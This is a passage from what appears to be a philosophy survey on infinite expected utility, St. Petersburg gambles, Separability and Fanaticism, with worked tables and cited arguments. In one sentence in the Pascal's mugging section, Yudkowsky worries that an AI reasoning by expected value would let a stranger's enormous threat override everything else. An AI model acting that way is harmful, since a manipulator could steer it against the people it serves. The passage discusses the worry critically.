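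Meacham replies that we learned to trust the opposing principles in finite cases and should restrict them to such cases. He has a good independent reason for restricting the double-or-nothing principle, and he credits it to Kenny Easwaran. A player starts with a sure payoff of 1 and keeps replacing the payoff with a double-or-nothing bet. After ten replacements, the player has a 1-in-1,024 chance of 1,024 and otherwise gets nothing. After infinitely many, the player is certain to have nothing. Everyone must therefore deny that an infinite series of such bets always preserves value. Meacham also limits the principle about averages to finitely many states, but he offers no comparable argument for doing so.

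Incomparability also has drawbacks. Suppose a coin game ends after n tosses and a final toss decides whether the player wins or loses 2ⁿ⁺¹. On Meacham's theory, this bet is neither better nor worse than getting nothing, nor on a par with it. Adding a million to every payoff doesn't change this, because the expected gains and losses are still infinite, so the theory allows a person to turn down the improved bet. The theory's defence of Stochastic Equivalence is also vulnerable to the pair of swaps described above. The theory correctly ranks X₁ + X₂ above two copies of W, but a person who judges each swap separately will treat each one as an exchange of equals.

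### Shrinking the set of gambles

If utility is bounded, there are no gambles like W and the theorem does not apply. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, find the usual arguments for a bound weak. One such argument relies on the intuition that nobody should pay a fortune for a tiny chance of a huge prize. They distrust this intuition because people's judgments about large numbers are unreliable. In one well-known experiment, people were not willing to pay more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. Russell and Isaacs offer a different argument, which starts from how a person should respond to new information.

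Their example is about Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount and holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. A stranger offers her $100 and a ticket for a second game, played with another coin, in exchange for hers. The journey to make the exchange costs $50, so the offer looks good. When she arrives, she learns that the second game has ended and that its ticket is worth $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the second ticket had turned out to be worth, so her plan was certain to leave her worse off than staying at home.

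Foresight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the stranger will tell Lin the result of her game and then offer to exchange tickets if she pays $100. Lin knows that she would accept after hearing any result, but she now considers it a bad trade. She will therefore pay $50 to avoid the meeting, although she could meet the stranger, keep her ticket and save the money.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. It applies to any division of the possible states into a finite or infinite list of events, each with a positive probability. If option B is at least as good as option A given each event, then B must be at least as good overall, and if B is also better given one of the events, it must be better overall. Lin prefers the second ticket given any result of the first game, and the first ticket given any result of the second game, so the principle would require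 her to prefer each ticket to the other.

For finite lists, this is essentially Savage's sure-thing principle. Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for accepting the finite version support the infinite one equally well. People who violate either version can follow plans that are certain to turn out worse than an alternative, pay to avoid information, and reject the advice of a friend who shares their values and knows more. Some philosophers reply that Lin's choices at different times are like the choices of different people, each of whom acts rationally. If that reply works, it also undermines the argument for the finite version.

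The argument also counts against the first two escapes. Lin's story does not require the tickets to be equally good, so she gains nothing by dropping Stochastic Equivalence. Meacham's theory doesn't help her either, because it implies that the second ticket plus $50 is better than her own until she learns the result, and worse afterward.

The principle rules out unbounded real-number utilities but allows infinite value. Suppose that for Maggie any increase in the chance of a trip to the aquarium outweighs any change in the chance of a trip to the park. The aquarium is then infinitely better than the park, and no single real number can represent its value, but Maggie's preferences satisfy the principle. It does exclude an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before. Russell and Isaacs say that the theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues does not undermine their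 view, because it relies on utilities they have already excluded. They give the same answer to Meacham's case against the weak order.

Russell and Isaacs aren't sure that the principle is true, however. Vann McGee had objected that if utility is bounded, a person should give up a thousand years of bliss for a Snickers bar today, provided the bliss would start far enough in the future. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had imagined a Methuselah who would pay a dollar for any chance of extending his life, however small, if the extension were long enough. Russell and Isaacs find his preferences reasonable, but a bound on utility rules them out, along with many other gambles at long odds.

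Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) reaches a similar result in a different way. He assumes that no lottery is both better and worse than another, and that replacing every part of a lottery with something better improves the whole, even if there are infinitely many parts. He does not assume that preferences are complete or transitive, or that a utility function exists. He considers an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last, such as prizes of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on.

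| Prize | Probability | Replacement, decided by a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 or 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 or 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | 0 or 27 |

Each replacement is an improvement (an even chance of 3 is better than a sure 1, for example), so the new lottery should be better than the old one. But half of all the probability now goes to 0, half of the original 1/2 goes to 1, half of the original 1/4 goes to 3, and so on. These are the same chances as before, so the lottery is better than itself.

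If losses are also unlimited, a weaker assumption is enough to produce the contradiction. Suppose a lottery has prizes of +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair each gain with the loss after it, every pair is bad, so the lottery as a whole should be bad. But if we set the first gain aside and pair each loss with the gain after it, every part is good, so the lottery as a whole should be good.

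Christiano does not assume a weak order, so giving up that assumption is not enough to avoid his result. Meacham avoids it because he also denies that infinitely many improvements always add up to an improvement. Dropping Stochastic Equivalence does help, since the proof treats lotteries with the same chances as identical. Christiano thinks rejecting unbounded utility is by far the easiest way out, but he recognises that people may simply have unbounded preferences. He advises them to rank uncertain states of affairs directly instead of ranking probability distributions, and this is close to what Seidenfeld and colleagues concluded.

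A less drastic option is to keep unbounded utility and exclude gambles with infinite expectations. Christiano doubts that a realistic person can do this. He argues that anyone who thinks utility might be unbounded should give some positive probability to meeting a St. Petersburg game, and that any such probability, however small, makes the expectation of every option infinite. One commenter on Christiano's post gives a mathematical version of this worry, using an idealised reasoner who gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to the simpler ones. For any unbounded utility function that a computer can calculate, a short program describes a St. Petersburg game, so the reasoner's expectations are infinite.

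Christiano also considers banning all lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, but finds the ban hard to maintain. A person might face infinitely many possible decisions, each with only finitely many outcomes. That person's parents, whose choices affect all those decisions, would face an infinite mixture of their outcomes.

Another reply in the comments is that the ban goes further than necessary. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires only that the set of gambles a person can rank include every mixture of finitely many of its members. The gambles with finite expectations, which have already served as a consistent model of unbounded utility, meet this requirement, because any finite mixture of them also has a finite expectation. Christiano's proof requires preferences over every possible probability distribution, so it does not apply to this set.

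This answers the formal argument but leaves open whether anyone's actual beliefs belong in such a set. Christiano replied that his do not, because the expected number of happy people in the universe already seems to him to diverge in the same way as the St. Petersburg game. The commenter who pressed him was not fully convinced but agreed that the dispute depends on this point.

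## Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Philosophers have since used the theorem in a dispute about simpler choices, where one option offers a tiny chance of an enormous good. *Fanaticism* is the thesis that for any sure finite good and any probability above zero, a large enough finite good at that probability is better than the sure good. Petra Kosonen illustrates it in *Tiny probabilities of great value* with two charities. One saves a single life for certain. The other has a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives, and otherwise saves nobody. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so a person who maximises expected lives saved must choose it, even though it will almost certainly save nobody and the person the first charity would have saved will die.

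Pascal's mugging shows how a stranger could exploit such a person. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), which named the problem, the stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even the far smaller number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high, yet either number can be written with a few symbols. If the probability of a hypothesis depends on how briefly one can describe it, the number of lives at stake can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI reasoning this way would let such a threat override everything else.

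Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story as a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, whose utility is unbounded and proportional to his number of happy days. At first Pascal resists because he finds larger promises less credible. He thinks a return of 20,000 livres is much less likely than a return of 100. The mugger then asks how probable it is that he has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. The expected gain is 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. The mugger insists that his powers are finite, so doubts about infinite rewards, a common reply to Pascal's Wager, don't apply.

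Fanaticism implies that, at any given probability, some finite promise is large enough to justify paying the mugger. A person who accepts this can still refuse to pay if the probability they assign falls quickly enough as the promise grows. A similar question affects some arguments about humanity's future. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) defends research into alternatives to quantum theory partly because such research might lead to a more human-friendly form of future intelligence. The paper argues that even credences a thousand times lower than those it gives would justify the research, unless Pascal's mugging is a reason to reduce the estimated benefit very substantially.

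### From tiny chances to infinite value

Fanaticism concerns finite goods, but it leads to gambles with infinite value. Suppose it is true of happy lives. Then for each whole number n, there is some number of lives, xₙ, such that a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ is better than n lives for certain. These prizes can be combined into one gamble that pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8 and so on. For every n, this gamble includes the 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ and may pay something in the other cases too. By Stochastic Dominance, it is therefore better than any finite number of lives for certain, although every prize is finite.

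Prizes of (n + 1) × 2ⁿ are large enough for the construction to work for a person who maximises expected lives. But the construction works for any fanatic who accepts Stochastic Dominance, even one who never calculates an expectation. Such a person must rank the kind of gambles that cause trouble in the theorem.

### The argument from distant galaxies

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's argument for Fanaticism starts from *Separability*, the principle that X is better than Y exactly when X plus a background gamble B is better than Y plus B. B could be the number of happy lives in a distant galaxy that nobody here can affect. A similar idea is behind an old objection to the view that the best world is the one with the highest average quality of life. On that view, whether to have children could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit thought absurd.

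Russell presents the argument with a table like this one, in which only the number of happy lives matters, p is much larger than q, and N is much larger than n.

| Gamble | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | N | 0 | 0 |
| Less | 0 | n | 0 |
| B | n | 0 | 0 |
| More + B | N + n | 0 | 0 |
| Less + B | n | n | 0 |

Let p be 0.99 and q be 0.01. More is better than Less because it gives a much higher chance of many more lives. By Separability, More + B is then better than Less + B. Less + B gives n lives for certain, and More + B gives a 99 per cent chance of N + n lives. It is therefore worth accepting a one per cent lower chance in return for a large enough increase in lives.

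The same reasoning applies to smaller values of p and q in the same ratio. Each trade gives up one per cent of the remaining chance in return for a vast increase in the number of lives. After 2,000 trades, the chance is about one in 540 million. By transitivity, this long shot is better than the n lives the person started with. Further trades can bring the probability as close to zero as we like, which establishes Fanaticism.

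### The theorem in happy lives

Russell thinks this argument fails because Separability conflicts with Stochastic Dominance. He shows this by adapting the example of Seidenfeld and colleagues. W gives 2ⁿ happy lives, where n is the toss that gives the first head. If an extra coin lands heads, X gives 1 life and Y gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. If it lands tails, they trade places. (X and Y are the theorem's X₂ and X₁ with one life removed in every state.)

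| Extra coin | n | Probability | W | X | Y | X + Y | W + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads | 2 | 1/8 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Heads | 3 | 1/16 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Tails | 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails | 2 | 1/8 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails | 3 | 1/16 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

Because X₂ and X₁ are equivalent to W, X and Y offer the same chances as W but with one fewer life in each outcome, so W is better than both by Stochastic Dominance. Suppose one copy of W is played here and another, decided by the same tosses, is played in a distant galaxy. By Separability, replacing the local W with X makes things worse, and replacing the distant W with Y makes them worse again. W + W must therefore be better than X + Y, even though the two combinations give the same number of lives in every state.

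None of these steps uses expectations or depends on how a person weighs risk, including whether they care about improbable prizes. Someone who ignores every prize with a chance below one in a million still ranks W above X and Y, because each remaining prize is one life larger. They must still treat W + W and X + Y alike, so they violate Separability. Discounting small probabilities may be a way to reject Fanaticism, but it cannot restore both principles.

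Russell's argument uses Separability where the original theorem uses Coherent Indifference, and Separability is the stronger principle. Suppose a person whose preferences form a weak order is indifferent between X and Y. With −Y as the background gamble, Separability implies that they are also indifferent between X − Y and 0, as Coherent Indifference requires. Coherent Indifference applies only to cases of indifference and has no direct implications for other backgrounds. Russell needs the stronger principle because a galaxy cannot contain a negative number of happy lives, so −Y is not available. The stronger principle also lets him drop the assumption that every pair of gambles is comparable, so leaving some gambles unranked, as Meacham does, is not enough to save Separability.

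More finely graded infinite values don't help either. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of many sizes, and values the St. Petersburg gamble at log₂ ω, where ω is infinite. This improves on ordinary infinity because a 50% chance of the gamble is worth half as much as the gamble itself. But if value depends only on prizes and probabilities and adds up across gambles, the same contradiction follows: X and Y have the same value, W has a higher one, and X + Y must be worth less than W + W. Pedersen and Alexander avoid it by letting equivalent gambles differ in value. Hyperreal values also permit an extreme view related to Fanaticism, since any positive real probability of gaining ω, however small, is worth more than the St. Petersburg gamble.

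### Limits on value

A bounded utility is enough to avoid the 2009 theorem, but Separability still fails if the number of possible lives is unbounded. Suppose n lives have utility n/(n + 1), and one gamble gives a life on heads while another gives a life on tails. The two are equally good. If the heads gamble is added to each as a background, the first combination gives two lives on heads and none on tails, with an expected utility of 1/3. The second gives one life for certain, with a utility of 1/2. Adding the same background to both gambles has changed their ranking.

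The same happens in Russell's example. With this utility function, W is better than Y, but X + Y is better than X + W because Y gives the most lives when X gives only one.

Russell describes another way of limiting value that keeps both principles. It gives nearby lives and distant lives separate bounded utilities and adds the two. A distant background then contributes the same expected utility to every local option, so it can't change their ranking. In the table above, W + W and X + Y have the same total in every state, but W + W divides the lives equally between the two galaxies. Value now depends on how the lives are divided, so one option can be better than the other without contradiction.

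This model gives up *Compensation*, the principle that a large enough gain in one place can always make up for a loss in another. Suppose n lives in either of two places, one near and one far, have a utility of n/(n + 1), and the total is the sum for the two places. A world with nine lives in each place has a utility of 1.8. If the nearby lives disappear, no number of distant lives can raise the total above 1. Russell finds it strange that the value a galaxy can contain would be limited in this way.

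Fanaticism is false in this model because total utility has a limit. Russell proves more generally that Stochastic Dominance and full Separability rule out Fanaticism, given two modest assumptions about how near and distant outcomes compare. Separability, which seemed to support Fanaticism, is therefore evidence against it when we apply it without restriction.

### Ann and Bob

In the cases so far, the second gamble happens in a distant galaxy. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, uses an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues to show that a similar conflict arises between two people. Ann and Bob will both exist whatever happens, and the table shows their levels of welfare.

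| Extra coin | Option I: Ann | Option I: Bob | Total | Option II: Ann | Option II: Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2 |
| Tails | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2 |

Each person faces the chances of the St. Petersburg gamble under either option, so neither has a self-interested reason to favour one. Yet total welfare is always 2 higher under option II. Goodsell argues against *Anteriority*, the principle that two options are equally good if they offer each possible person the same chances. Even when restricted to cases like this one, the principle conflicts with the view that total welfare determines how good an outcome is. One could reply that total welfare isn't what matters, or that there is a limit to how good a life can be.

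In another of Goodsell's cases, every life has the same fixed quality and only the number of people varies. God tosses a coin until it lands tails, which takes n tosses, and then presses a red or a blue button at random. Saturn's representative has already arranged for the blue button to create 2ⁿ people on Saturn. You must choose which button will create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. Your choice doesn't change any possible person's chance of existing. But if you choose red, exactly one planet gains 2ⁿ people, and if you choose blue, either both do or neither does. If the lives are good, Stochastic Dominance favours red. What happens on Saturn is therefore relevant to what you should do on Jupiter, even though you can't affect Saturn. Goodsell concludes that the Egyptian objection to average views is no longer decisive.

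With infinitely many people, a limit on how good each life can be does not prevent the conflict. Hong and Russell's *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (2024) describes two infinite teams, Red and Blue, each divided into groups, with 2 to the power n² people in group n of each team. In both games, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. In the first game, another coin selects a team, and if the first head comes on toss n, everyone in group n of that team gets a cake. In the second game, nobody gets a cake if the first toss lands heads, but if the first head comes on toss n + 1, everyone in group n of both teams gets one. Each person has the same chance of a cake in both games, but the first game always hands out more cakes. For example, if the first head comes on the second toss, the first game gives out 16 cakes and the second gives out 4. Many theories that discount small probabilities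 face this paradox too.

### Weaker forms of Separability

The clash between Separability and Stochastic Dominance involves gambles with infinitely many possible results. Russell therefore considers *Simple Separability*, which applies only to gambles with finitely many. Simple Separability is consistent with Stochastic Dominance, and together they imply Fanaticism by an argument that doesn't need a long series of trades.

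For example, suppose Safe gives one life for certain, while Risky gives five lives with probability 4/16 and otherwise none. The background gives no lives if Risky succeeds, and otherwise it is equally likely to give one, two, three or four.

| Probability | 4/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
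| Safe + background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Risky + background | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both combinations can give any number of lives from 1 to 5. Their probabilities differ only in that Safe + background gives an extra 1/16 to the worst result, 1, and Risky + background gives it to the best result, 5. Risky + background is therefore better by Stochastic Dominance, so Risky is better than Safe by Simple Separability. With a longer list of background results, the same method shows that a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives is better than one life for certain.

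Russell leaves open whether Simple Separability is true, but he doubts that anyone can justify it without also justifying the full principle. If distant events are irrelevant because we can't affect them, the number of results they could have shouldn't matter. Wilkinson accepts this objection in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* and adds others. Simple Separability would allow a decision today to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St. Petersburg game. It might also rarely apply in practice, since a reasonable person's uncertainty about the distant past may well cover infinitely many possible values.

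Wilkinson restricts Separability differently. He allows the background to have infinitely many possible results but requires it to be probabilistically independent of both options, so that learning how the background turns out gives no information about how either option turns out. This blocks Russell's contradiction because W, X and Y all depend on the same tosses. Wilkinson sees no way to construct a similar contradiction for independent gambles, though he does not prove that none exists.

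The restricted principle still supports Fanaticism. Let Safe give a value v for certain, and let Risky give a much larger value V with a tiny probability. Add independent uncertainty about the value of events in ancient Egypt, covering a very wide range of good and bad results. Safe lifts the total past a given level only if the Egyptian contribution falls short of that level by v or less, which is improbable when the range is so wide. Risky seldom yields V, but when it does, it can make up for a much larger shortfall. Christian Tarsney proved that for suitable backgrounds, Risky raises the probability of passing each level by more than Safe does. Risky plus the background is then better by Stochastic Dominance, so Risky is better than Safe.

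Wilkinson considers several reasons for accepting the restricted principle but not the full one. One is that we should keep as much of Separability as Stochastic Dominance and transitivity allow. Another is that adding a correlated gamble can double or hedge a bet, which seems relevant to a cautious person. He rejects this second reason because his own principle permits almost no caution. Tarsney's result applies whenever one option has a higher expected value than another, so the principle leads to nearly all the verdicts of expected value theory. Russell and Isaacs's Countable Sure Thing Principle would also support the restricted principle, but conflicts with Fanaticism.

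Wilkinson's preferred justification is a weaker principle, which he calls the *Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle*. It says that if one option is better in every case we might learn we are in, and the cases differ only by a constant added to every result, then that option is better overall. For example, if we learn that Egypt contributed 1,000 units of value, we face Safe and Risky with 1,000 added to every result, and if it contributed 2,000, we face the same pair with 2,000 added. The principle doesn't apply to Lin's choice between two St. Petersburg tickets, because each possible prize on one ticket leaves her comparing a different fixed sum with the other ticket, so the pairs are not shifted copies of each other.

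But a critic of Fanaticism can accept this principle. Anyone who maximises a bounded expected utility satisfies it, because they satisfy the stronger principle of Russell and Isaacs. The critic can instead reject another assumption Wilkinson's argument needs, that adding the same known value to both options never changes their ranking. Russell calls this *Background Independence*. Wilkinson finds it plausible because he thinks differences in value are more fundamental than absolute amounts.

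Rejecting Background Independence means that even what we know for certain about ancient Egypt could affect what we should do now. If all lives are happy, a bounded utility function that gives n lives utility −2⁻ⁿ satisfies Background Independence, because each extra life in the background halves the expected utility of every option and leaves their order unchanged. But if we extend the function to bad lives by counting them as negative, it falls without limit. A tiny risk of a terrible enough result is then worse than a guaranteed serious loss, which is a negative form of Fanaticism. Russell proves more generally that Background Independence, a finite sure-thing principle, Stochastic Equivalence and some assumptions about comparing and compensating for losses together imply Fanaticism about gains, losses or both.

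### The cost of rejecting Fanaticism

Common sense is strongly against Fanaticism, and Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that common sense requires a more moderate view. But Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, lists four problems with moderation. A person who rejects Fanaticism must turn down some attractive trades. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings must depend on remote events that they can't affect. And they will often fail to rank gambles as they already know they would if they learned more.

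Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the first drawback with a devil who visits a person with one year to live. He offers ten happy years with probability 0.999, and otherwise immediate death. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and each further offer multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by 0.1 per cent. After about 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving. To avoid this, the person must at some point refuse a tenfold increase in years for a tiny reduction in probability, or give up transitivity.

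The fourth cost affects fanatics as well. Wilkinson's argument for Fanaticism relies on the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever the answer to some question, then it is no better now. But fanatics who accept Stochastic Dominance are in the same position as Lin. If they are offered two independent St. Petersburg-style tickets, they prefer the one with slightly larger prizes, although they know that they will prefer the other once they learn the first one's result. Russell concludes that the principle Wilkinson uses, together with Stochastic Dominance, counts against Fanaticism.

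In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that the usual examples make rejecting Fanaticism look easier than it is. A voter's preferred candidate usually has a moderate chance of winning already, and one vote raises that chance very slightly. The voter is almost never choosing between certain defeat and a tiny chance of victory. Efforts to prevent human extinction are similar. Someone who dislikes tiny chances of huge goods should presumably also dislike giving up a sure benefit for a tiny increase in a moderate chance. But Tarsney shows that an unrestricted rule against such sacrifices conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences never run in a circle, that one should respect a minimal form of dominance, and that any outcome could be better or worse.

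Bounded utility doesn't fully satisfy the intuition either. It limits how much a person will sacrifice for a small chance of a large benefit, but at middling probabilities it can favour the same sacrifices as expected value theory. Tarsney therefore prefers a view that permits incomplete preferences, on which a person need not rank either the sure benefit or the gamble above the other.
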